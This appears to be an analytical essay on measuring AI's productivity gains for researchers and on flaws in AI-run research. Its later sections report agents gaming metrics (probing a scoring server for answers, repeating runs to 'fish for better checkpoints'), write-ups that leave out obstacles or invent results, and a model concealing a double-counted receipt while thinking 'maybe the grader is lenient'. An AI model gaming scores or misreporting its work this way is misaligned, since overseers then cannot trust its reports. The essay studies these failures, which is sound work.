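Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This suggests they value the tools highly, but METR doesn't give the result much weight, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when an employee produces more.

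People may also leave out some of the work when they estimate how long a job took with AI. Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, interviewed 14 IT professionals. One said that a data workflow used to take three or four days, and that AI now supplied the code and instructions in 15 to 30 minutes. That covers only the time to get a draft, and interviewees also described rewriting prompts, testing scripts and checking documentation. Abou Khamis and colleagues found that this work was largely invisible when people assessed productivity.

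Several interviewees had also come to see AI-aided speed as normal, so working by hand felt frustratingly slow. If that feeling affects memory, people who haven't worked without AI for a year may remember unaided work as slower than it was, and so overestimate how much time AI saves. Fourteen interviews can't establish this, but it could make survey answers less reliable as people use AI more.

### Records of agents at work

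Records of what people do with AI avoid some problems of memory, but not the problem of new tasks. METR's example is Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it appeared to cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup. A standard economic approximation then gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.17. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people choose to bring Claude the requests it handles well. Claude may translate a paragraph five times faster than a translator could, without speeding up all of the translator's work that much.

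OpenAI has published two sets of records from its own research organisation. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. A second *Research acceleration* (2026) report followed in November. By October, the median had risen to $2,400 a day and agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

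These figures measure how much researchers use AI, not how much it helps them. An agent that spends all night on a dead end adds to the total just like one that finds a bug. OpenAI also reported in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power too, so AI may not explain all of the increase.

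Records of requests for help are more convincing. Researchers at OpenAI have been posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and fewer people have been attending the office hours where teams helped with failing experiments. One team stopped holding its sessions. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Agents were apparently answering well enough that researchers didn't need to ask a colleague. The researchers' experiments presumably worked afterwards, which is a better test of an answer than whether it sounds right.

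OpenAI has tried to measure success more directly. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of task, with a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

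At a success rate of 46%, delegating tasks can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long it takes to explain a task and check the result. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and a failed attempt is useless. If explaining and checking take half an hour, the researcher spends an average of 30 + 0.54 × 180, or about 127 minutes, and works 1.4 times as fast. If they take more than 83 minutes, delegating takes longer on average than doing the task without help. Running several agents at once reduces waiting time, but the researcher still has to check each result.

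The calculation also assumes that the researcher recognises every failure. Someone who accepts every result after half an hour seems to work six times as fast, but more than half of the results are bad. OpenAI's figures don't include how often its researchers accept failed work.

The success rates have weaknesses too. In the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those where the outcome was uncertain. Researchers may well find those tasks hard to judge too. And as The Rundown AI points out, the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing tasks that agents can do. That would be an improvement in their judgement about AI, but the success rates would then overstate how much the agents themselves had improved.

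In interviews, OpenAI's researchers had mixed views of the agents. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning poor work produced in bulk. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important ideas for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The complaints show that the researchers notice some bad output, which suggests that they don't accept everything the agents produce. But we can't tell from the complaints how much bad work the researchers miss.

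OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is implicitly a question about value. If six people with agents are as useful as ten without them, each produces about 1.7 times as much (10 ÷ 6), which is within the range of value answers in METR's survey. The figure would be a little lower if the last few people on a team contribute less than the first few, as they often do.

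### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. This does not show that they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. In July 2026, Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research the increase implies.

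Kwa starts with a standard economic model in which research output Y depends on the amount of code C and of all other work N:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged, it multiplies research output by

U = M^β

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

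This model fixes how easily researchers can substitute code for other work, so Kwa also tries other models. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and discussion, researchers would spend less of their time coding as AI made it faster, and the code could have grown eightfold only with a large coding speedup, about 23 times in one version. If code can replace much of the other work, researchers would spend more of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5 times would be enough for the same growth. U stays between 2.75 and 2.91 because a larger speedup on a smaller part of the job is worth about as much as a smaller speedup on a larger part.

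This stability is partly luck, because Anthropic's figure for M is close to e², or about 7.4, where small changes in how easily code replaces other work have almost no effect on U. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, a possibility Kwa also considers, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, U in the simple model is the cube root of 8, or 2. If they spent a quarter, it is about 1.7. Anthropic could presumably measure this share, but Kwa had to guess it and used roughly the median of what people thought reasonable when asked.

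The eightfold figure may also exaggerate the amount of useful code, because AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, programmers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (between 1.22 and 2.57) when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and lowers the estimate of U to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordy code explains much more than this, because code per person kept rising after AI was already writing most of it, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026.

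Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. People may also write code with AI because they enjoy it.

That last possibility is a serious problem for the method. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, so a large increase in code counts as a sign that the code is valuable. But researchers who overestimate how much AI helps would also write a lot of code with it, which would inflate the estimated uplift. Kwa calls the assumption somewhat dubious and cites the misjudgement in METR's first trial, but thinks the effect is secondary and that the misjudgement came partly from inexperience with AI.

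Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make a researcher at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive. The true figure could be higher, because the estimate assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times faster, the simple model's result would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Kwa had Claude check the mathematics, but no other person did.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who worked on the early-2025 trial, agrees that AI may have doubled researchers' productivity but thinks Kwa changed his view too much based on one measure. In Rush's example, AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and about half of it has very little value. That leaves about 2.5 times as much real code, for which the simple model gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also thinks that who Anthropic counts as a contributor matters more than Kwa allows.

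Rush's objection about the strength of the evidence seems right. Moderate changes to a few uncertain assumptions lower the estimate from nearly 3 to about 1.6, and the line count can't show which assumptions are correct. Still, getting the estimate down to 1 is hard without assuming that nearly all the extra code is worthless.

### From code to finished software

Other records cover software releases and use as well as coding. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared software developers who used AI with those who did not. AI increased coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. AI also led to more releases in popular app stores, without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews.

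The researchers attribute this to the work that people still do. AI mostly speeds up the beginning of software development, and the code then has to wait for people to do the rest. It is harder to interpret why downloads didn't keep pace with the number of new apps. The new apps may be Cadillac tasks that few people want, but users also have limited time for apps, so twice as many good ones wouldn't lead to twice as many downloads.

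These results allow a rough check on Kwa's exponent. If 2.8 times as much code led to 1.3 times as many releases, the exponent linking them is about 0.25, half of what Kwa assumed. Applied to Anthropic's eightfold increase, it gives an uplift of 1.7. This doesn't replace Kwa's estimate, because a software release is quite different from a research result and 2.8 times is the top of the range for coding activity. But it is a reason to favour the lower part of the estimate's range.

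### Where surveys and records agree

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked instead at how fast the company's models were improving. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

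This measure should be lower than the uplift of a single researcher, because it includes everything that affects the company's progress, such as computing power and the ideas of its staff. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up overall progress by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77 times. If METR's 80% means four fifths of the extra speed, AI alone accounts for a pace of about 1.7, which is close to Kwa's figure. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Lorica reports that the estimate of total acceleration varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

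| Evidence | Multiplier | What it counts | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of technical workers, speed | 3 | Probably time on new tasks | People guess the time without AI |
| Survey of technical workers, value | 1.4 to 2 | Value in the workers' own opinion | Few people replied; questions were hard |
| Survey at OpenAI, headcount | About 1.7 | Value to a team | The trade was hypothetical |
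| Merged code at Anthropic | 8 | Lines of code | Code may be long or useless |
| Research output inferred from that code | About 1.6 to 2.8 | Research per person | Assumes how researchers spend their time |
| Developers' code and releases | Up to 2.8 and 1.3 | Activity and finished software | Releases differ in value |
| Anthropic's model improvement | 1.9 | Pace of the whole company | Other causes; much evidence withheld |

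The largest figures in the table come from counting lines of code and from asking people how fast they work. Estimates of value are lower, mostly between 1.3 and 2.5, whether they come from surveys or records. Both surveys and records indicate that AI makes technical workers more productive in 2026, but that the gain is smaller than the time they feel they save. The ordering of the three kinds of uplift also predicts this gap, even for people who judge their time perfectly.

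But the estimates are less independent than they look. Kwa cites METR's survey as a reason to reject very low figures, and METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on employee surveys as well as technical data. If workers in general overrate AI, the error could affect several rows of the table. The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* gives some reason to suspect that they do. It found that studies of people's perceptions are mostly positive, while objective or statistically tested results are neutral or negative much more often. But the review combined 187 different measures, so some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things.

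A better study would ask researchers each month what they gained from AI and compare their answers with what they produced. METR made this comparison on a tiny scale when it checked extreme answers, and the estimate was too high in both cases where METR could see the work. METR also recommends surveying managers, who may be less biased about an employee's productivity than the employee is. A manager can compare people and see which results the team used, but may know little about how much checking the work needed.

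### Records of checking

None of these productivity measures shows whether people accept wrong output, but some records show how often people question it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or revisions. All three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it.

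It is hard to say whether a third is too little. Some answers are obviously fine, and a scientist who asks for a summary may check it against the original paper, which leaves no trace in the chat. On the other hand, a scientist who asks the chatbot to check its own answer may believe a wrong reply. Within the same kind of task, the scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more scientific expertise. Mistakes are probably harder to spot there, so the scientists seem to direct some of their attention sensibly.

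OpenAI's September report contains a similar record for agents. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The researchers must have been watching the agents closely enough to notice that they needed help. But people intervene only when they notice a problem, so neither the chat logs nor the agent logs can be used to count the problems nobody noticed. Counting those requires checking the finished work for mistakes.

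## AI-run research examined by experts

Some researchers have let AI agents run whole research projects and then had experts examine the finished work. The experts found four kinds of error: wrong results, claims that went further than the evidence supported, gamed metrics, and write-ups that omitted a problem that would have changed the reader's mind. An agent games a metric when it raises its score without getting better at what people use the score to measure. Someone who reads only the write-up is much more likely to notice some of these errors than others.

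### Claims that went beyond the evidence

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a central question from each of two machine-learning papers that people had written but not yet published, and gave it to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, and it had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, but they had spent months on the same questions and could judge in detail whether the agents had made progress.

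Both reviewers rejected the papers, scoring one 1 out of 6 and the other 2. The lower-scoring paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto wanted a way to use signals from inside such a model to detect when it becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried a few internal signals, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

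The agent also proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen recognised it as either an existing method or part of another one, but couldn't tell which because the main text and the appendix described different procedures. The detector beat two established ones on artificial data, but the agent had written its own version of at least one of them, although the original code was public. The agent didn't compare the detectors on real data, where its own detector's discrimination score fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

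Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute posed the other question, which was whether developers can break a language model's personality down into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Such traits can affect how likely a model is to cheat or to act without permission. The agent picked five traits, such as formality and cheerfulness, without a good reason, and its results did not hold when it tried ten. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a model that had picked up only the vocabulary would have scored well.

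An expert could find these flaws by reading the papers, partly because the agents were candid. Nguyen gave the paper the lowest possible score but praised how honestly it described its limitations. Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to reach a better conclusion. In five cases, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, but the main agent caught the false result before the final draft.

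AI reviewers found many of the same flaws. Each agent had a separate AI review its drafts, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The citations were accurate, but they could have given a trusting reader too good an impression of the papers.

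Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators, who study AI agents for a living, what would go wrong. Most correctly expected the main problem to be poor judgement and a lack of creativity. But nine also expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. They underestimated the agents at engineering, which the agents did best and almost entirely without help.

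Two papers are a small sample. Some of the team also openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, which may have affected how they read the logs. But the failures weren't limited to one model, since GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes on Nguyen's question. Newer models may do better, but they still fall short on some professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

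### Scores that rose for the wrong reasons

The agents that Wen and colleagues had asked to train a strong model under a weaker teacher had a score to aim at, the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (a − w) ÷ (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the correct answers, and a is the strong model's accuracy when trained with the agents' method. If w is 60% and s is 80%, a PGR of 0.97 means the strong model reaches 79.4% with the agents' method.

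Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 on a task that involved predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The work took five days and cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and scored only 0.23. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and worked for 800 hours in total. Still, the gap is very large, and the agents' score came from data they had not trained on.

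The agents also found several ways to cheat. On coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and whether that model's solutions tended to be right. They ran the solutions to test them, which made the weak model's judgements irrelevant. They trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. They extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up. The researchers had tried hard to make the tests resistant to cheating, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

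Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, changing only the settings. The best idea worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also tried one of the top ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been due to chance, though they suspect they had not set it up well.

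Some of the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data escaped a common test, which is to try the method on harder questions of the same kind, because they raised scores on those questions too. A reader who saw good results on both sets would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the method was sound.

Chen and colleagues tested their agents' methods more widely in a later study, which Anthropic presented as building on this one. The agents' best methods for reducing misbehaviour such as deception worked on benchmarks. They also improved safety in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model over several turns of conversation, and on a model 4.5 times as large. The gains are therefore less likely to come from quirks of a single benchmark.

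*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique. Owen and Bye gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the results with a technique people had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique, and neither could search the internet.

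On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and Sol raised its score partly by means the task did not allow. When Owen and Bye corrected for both, the figure fell to 15%, which Sol seems to have achieved by copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a technique does nothing, and its score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like an improvement. The transcripts show that both models knew this would make their scores misleadingly high. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training).

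### Problems missing from the write-up

A reader could have discounted these scores if the models had explained how they got them. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both models described their techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had very little effect. They also barely acknowledged the earlier work that their reasoning showed they had drawn on.

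Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The problem was that the write-ups left out what mattered, so checking each sentence would not have exposed it. Owen and Bye had to compare the write-ups with the transcripts and check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, got the highest score of any model on this task. It built its method from a partial copy of the human technique, without attribution. Owen and Bye recognized the copying because Astra had searched the starting code for the technique's name. A reader who didn't know the original paper might have mistaken Astra's method for a discovery.

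GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported that its idea had failed. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a technique that beat a baseline, so a model whose technique didn't work would have had to report failing the task, whereas a research paper can present a negative result. One or two runs can't establish this explanation, but they suggest that a model's honesty on one project is weak evidence of its honesty on another.

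Agents also leave problems out of reports on more ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two of its tests. But the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

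Such an omission could easily mislead a researcher. Suppose an agent has to test a model on four sets of questions, can't find the file for one of them, and reports that the model passed every test it ran. The statement is true, but the researcher will probably think the model passed all four.

### Wrong answers, and right answers that experts marked wrong

When an agent and an expert disagree, the expert is sometimes wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with internet access, solved 49 at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

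At first Astra seemed to have made several more errors. Chandra and colleagues then consulted the specialists, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions and corrected them, after which Astra's answer was right in every case. The study would have understated Astra's accuracy if everyone had trusted the original solutions. Other physics tests seem to have similar flaws. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who regraded the answers found broken evaluations, and that leading models were close to the maximum score.

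Chandra and colleagues could find these mistakes because they could compare the agent's solution to each problem with a specialist's. Most research has no such answer key. The comparison would still miss a mistake that both the specialist and the agent had made, but this should be rare because the answers were numbers that were hard to guess. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, though, so they may occasionally have shared an error with the agents.

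The other agents made more real errors, some of which would have been obvious to an expert. In one problem, about black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors. In one, it took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data specified in the problem. GLM also got a sign wrong early in a series of linked problems, which made its later answers wrong. A reader could have found these mistakes by following the working, but they would have been hard to spot from the final number alone.

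Sign errors occur in AI-written mathematics too. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. That is about 0.4% of the manuscripts, but the error rate could be higher, since nobody could have read them all in a day. For nearly half of the manuscripts, OpenAI also supplied proofs that a computer can check, which rule out this kind of error. Readers have to check the rest, as they do most human mathematics. Distrusting the whole collection because of the three withdrawals would mean rejecting a great deal of correct work.

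### What readers can tell without the code

A paper about an experiment describes the evidence for its result but, unlike a proof, doesn't contain it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects assessments of AI-written papers. They had three coding agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, and assessed each paper both with and without the code and logs behind it.

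The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the tool that had recommended accepting some of the drafts in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, read only the manuscripts. It rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as human submissions to a leading conference. On a ten-point scale, the AI papers averaged 5.45, and the human submissions, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate, averaged 5.42.

Other AI reviewers then read the papers along with the code and logs. On average, they scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower than the Stanford tool had, Kimi Code's 0.86 lower and Codex's 0.42 lower. These reviewers may have been stricter than the Stanford tool, so access to the code may not explain the whole drop. The manual audit is stronger evidence. Two of the researchers compared every paper's reported results with the agent's saved files. The results did not match in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of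 Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

These agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, and newer models may invent fewer results. But even a rare made-up number looks the same on the page as a real one. Other weaknesses were easier to see. For example, Codex often described its papers as pilot studies, which alerts readers that the experiments were too small to settle much.

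The Stanford tool was also poor at judging human papers. Its average score was 5.59 for papers the conference had accepted and 5.34 for those it had rejected. If the scores follow bell curves with the spreads Zhang and colleagues report, an accepted paper would outscore a rejected one only about 60% of the time, a discrimination score of 0.60. The people who judged AI exam answers for Steyvers and colleagues did about as well. Conference decisions are an imperfect standard, though. Kirgis and colleagues note that two committees at another conference disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both assessed.

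*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 166 papers on AI, which a system wrote without human help. Volunteers submitted 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They thought some were strong, but they often found integrity problems here too, along with narrow experiments and weak methods. Two of the named reviewers had helped to build the system. Tang and colleagues kept the failures as well as the successes, so the collection gives a fairer picture than a few selected papers would.

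| Error | Example | Can a reader see it in the write-up? | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result: calculation | Formulas for the wrong number of dimensions | Yes, if the working is there and the reader can follow it | A separate solution |
| Wrong result: experiment | A reported number that differs from the saved one | Rarely | The agent's files |
| Overstated claim: conclusion | A few failed signals treated as proof that none can work | Yes, if the agent reports its experiments honestly | A careful expert |
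| Overstated claim: novelty | An existing detector presented as a contribution | Only if the reader knows the earlier work | An expert or the agent's transcript |
| Gamed metric: repeated runs | The best of many nearly identical runs | Only if the agent mentions them | Logs and fresh runs |
| Gamed metric: shortcut | The weak model's judgements bypassed by running the code | Sometimes, if the agent describes its method fully | The code and tests on different tasks |
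| Omitted problem | A missing file that the agent doesn't mention | No | Logs of the work |

Readers who see only write-ups may therefore overrate their ability to find errors. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 40 are sound, 30 have flaws that an expert can see in the text, and 30 have flaws that show up only in the logs. An expert who reads just the papers might reject the 30 with visible flaws and accept the other 70. They would then have accepted half of the flawed papers, and 43% of the papers they accepted would be flawed, but they would know only about the flaws they caught.

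## Whether the same errors carry over to alignment research

An expert who accepts a paper with a hidden flaw doesn't find out that anything went wrong, and so has no reason to trust the AI less next time. In most fields, somebody eventually finds the flaw. The worry about AI-aided alignment work is that nobody would find it in time. The argument has four steps:

1. People judge how much AI helps them, and whether its output is sound, partly from indirect cues such as ease, polish and apparent effort.
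2. AI changes these cues without changing the truth to match.
3. Many claims in alignment research get no quick feedback.
4. Researchers could therefore go on trusting bad AI output for a long time.

The conclusion is only that overtrust could last, not that it is common. Even so, some steps in the argument have much better evidence than others.

### Feeling faster and trusting too much

Programmers in the trial by Becker and colleagues thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, but they were still strict about its code and rejected most of its suggestions. So the trial doesn't show that people who overestimate their speed with AI also miss its errors.

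If the same cause produced both errors, the people who most overestimate their speedup would also accept the most bad output. Neither of the obvious experiments can test this. Becker and colleagues didn't count the bugs that the programmers missed. Shaw and Nave found that participants mostly followed faulty advice once they had asked for it, but didn't ask them how long the puzzles had seemed to take. Until somebody measures both errors in the same people, the fact that people misjudge how much time AI saves them is very weak evidence that they also trust its output too much.

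The case for overtrust therefore depends on experiments that tested trust directly. In these experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers even though the answers were no more accurate, and consultants did worse on a business case when they used GPT-4, which handled it badly. But Viet Nguyen, who had spent months on a question before an AI agent wrote a paper about it, gave the paper the lowest possible score. Alignment researchers who know a problem well probably rely less on cues such as length than the people in most of these experiments, who were students, online participants, consultants and programmers, but how much less is a guess.

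### When detail stops being a sign of truth

Relying on a cue is reasonable as long as it correlates with the truth. In an example from Carlsmith, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could, so the story would be much weaker evidence.

Carlsmith points out that people usually evaluate work both by inspecting it and by considering the process that produced it. When readers check the argument in a colleague's paper, they also know that the colleague was probably trying to get it right. They often know much less about what an AI system's training rewarded. A reader who trusts an AI-written paper as much as the same paper from a colleague is therefore relying on evidence about the process that they don't have.

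Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a few partners in April, contains a small example. A user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model said that it does, and gave an elaborate reason why some code seemed to assume otherwise. It then reversed itself, said the interface would return an error, and called its earlier reason far-fetched. It had relied on an outdated line of documentation that it recalled from memory. The user asked it to run a test, which showed that the interface accepts such messages. Both answers had sounded confident, so the user could not have told from their tone which was right.

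Bowkis and colleagues go further and argue that reviewers will find it harder to catch errors in research done by AI than in research done by people. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. And agents can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

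These are mostly reasons to expect a problem rather than measurements of one. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of attempts. But they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and anyone who knows that a task is impossible will disbelieve a report of success.

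Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a more worrying example. An early version of the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it was about to count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it said it would include both charges and mention the overlap. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and at the same point the translation included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although there was no mention of a grader in the task. The final report gave the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap. Such translations may be inaccurate, but Bowkis and colleagues predict this kind of error, and a reader would have little reason to look for it there.

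The second step of the argument also becomes weaker as models improve, because polished output is then more often correct. When Anthropic planted obvious flaws in data or analysis code, Opus 5 pointed them out every time. But on a set of factual questions, it gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than Opus 4.8, because it declined to answer less often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. So although Opus 5 is now good at finding some kinds of mistake, its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right on questions that readers can't check.

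### How much of the field goes without feedback

Mistakes of this kind matter less if a test soon exposes them, and much of alignment research is tested. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* suggests that many alignment research tasks are ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging large programs and finding good training data. A researcher who trusts bad output there may discover the mistake within hours.

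Carlsmith has met people who think the untestable part of alignment research is the only part that matters, and others who think it is nearly irrelevant. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of this untestable research. But the nearer goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and he is cautiously optimistic that researchers can get there mainly with more experiments of the kind they already run.

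A commenter on Carlsmith's essay is less hopeful, arguing that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue, whereas people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. This overstates the difference, since experiments can measure how often a model lies or cheats in a test. But they can't directly measure whether a more powerful model would behave well when misbehaviour would be catastrophic, because nobody can safely run that experiment.

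Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that testable tasks are as free of judgement as they look. An agent that attacks a model to find bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model does. Each choice affects the result, and a working program is no evidence that the choices were good. Somebody must then combine many such results to judge overall whether the next model is safe. Carlsmith agrees that this last step is at least partly conceptual. So even if only a small share of alignment research lacks feedback, that share may include the judgement that a developer's decision depends on.

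Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that researchers who automate alignment research could wrongly believe they have succeeded. This could happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive them. Automated alignment research could also fail for reasons unrelated to overtrust, such as the AI sabotaging the work or the researchers finding no solution and knowing it.

Science often recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues note that this has worked better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Carlsmith compares alignment research with AI capabilities research, where a company that loses a training run to misplaced trust loses some money and tries again. If misplaced trust leads to a flawed argument that a dangerous system is safe, there may be no second try. This supports the fourth step for a few important decisions, but much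 less for the average paper on honesty tests, because another team can find the mistake when it tries to build on the result.

### Whether AI can help judge AI

To address these problems, Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and then using it to improve the evaluation of the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can reach those results with the model's help. If one method of working with the model succeeds much more often than others, that is evidence for using that method on questions where nobody knows the answer.

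Researchers could also study how a model's behaviour carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Suppose people can check answers to physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They can train a model on the first level and see whether it does well on the second. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on the third. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work with a model that is deliberately manipulating the evidence.

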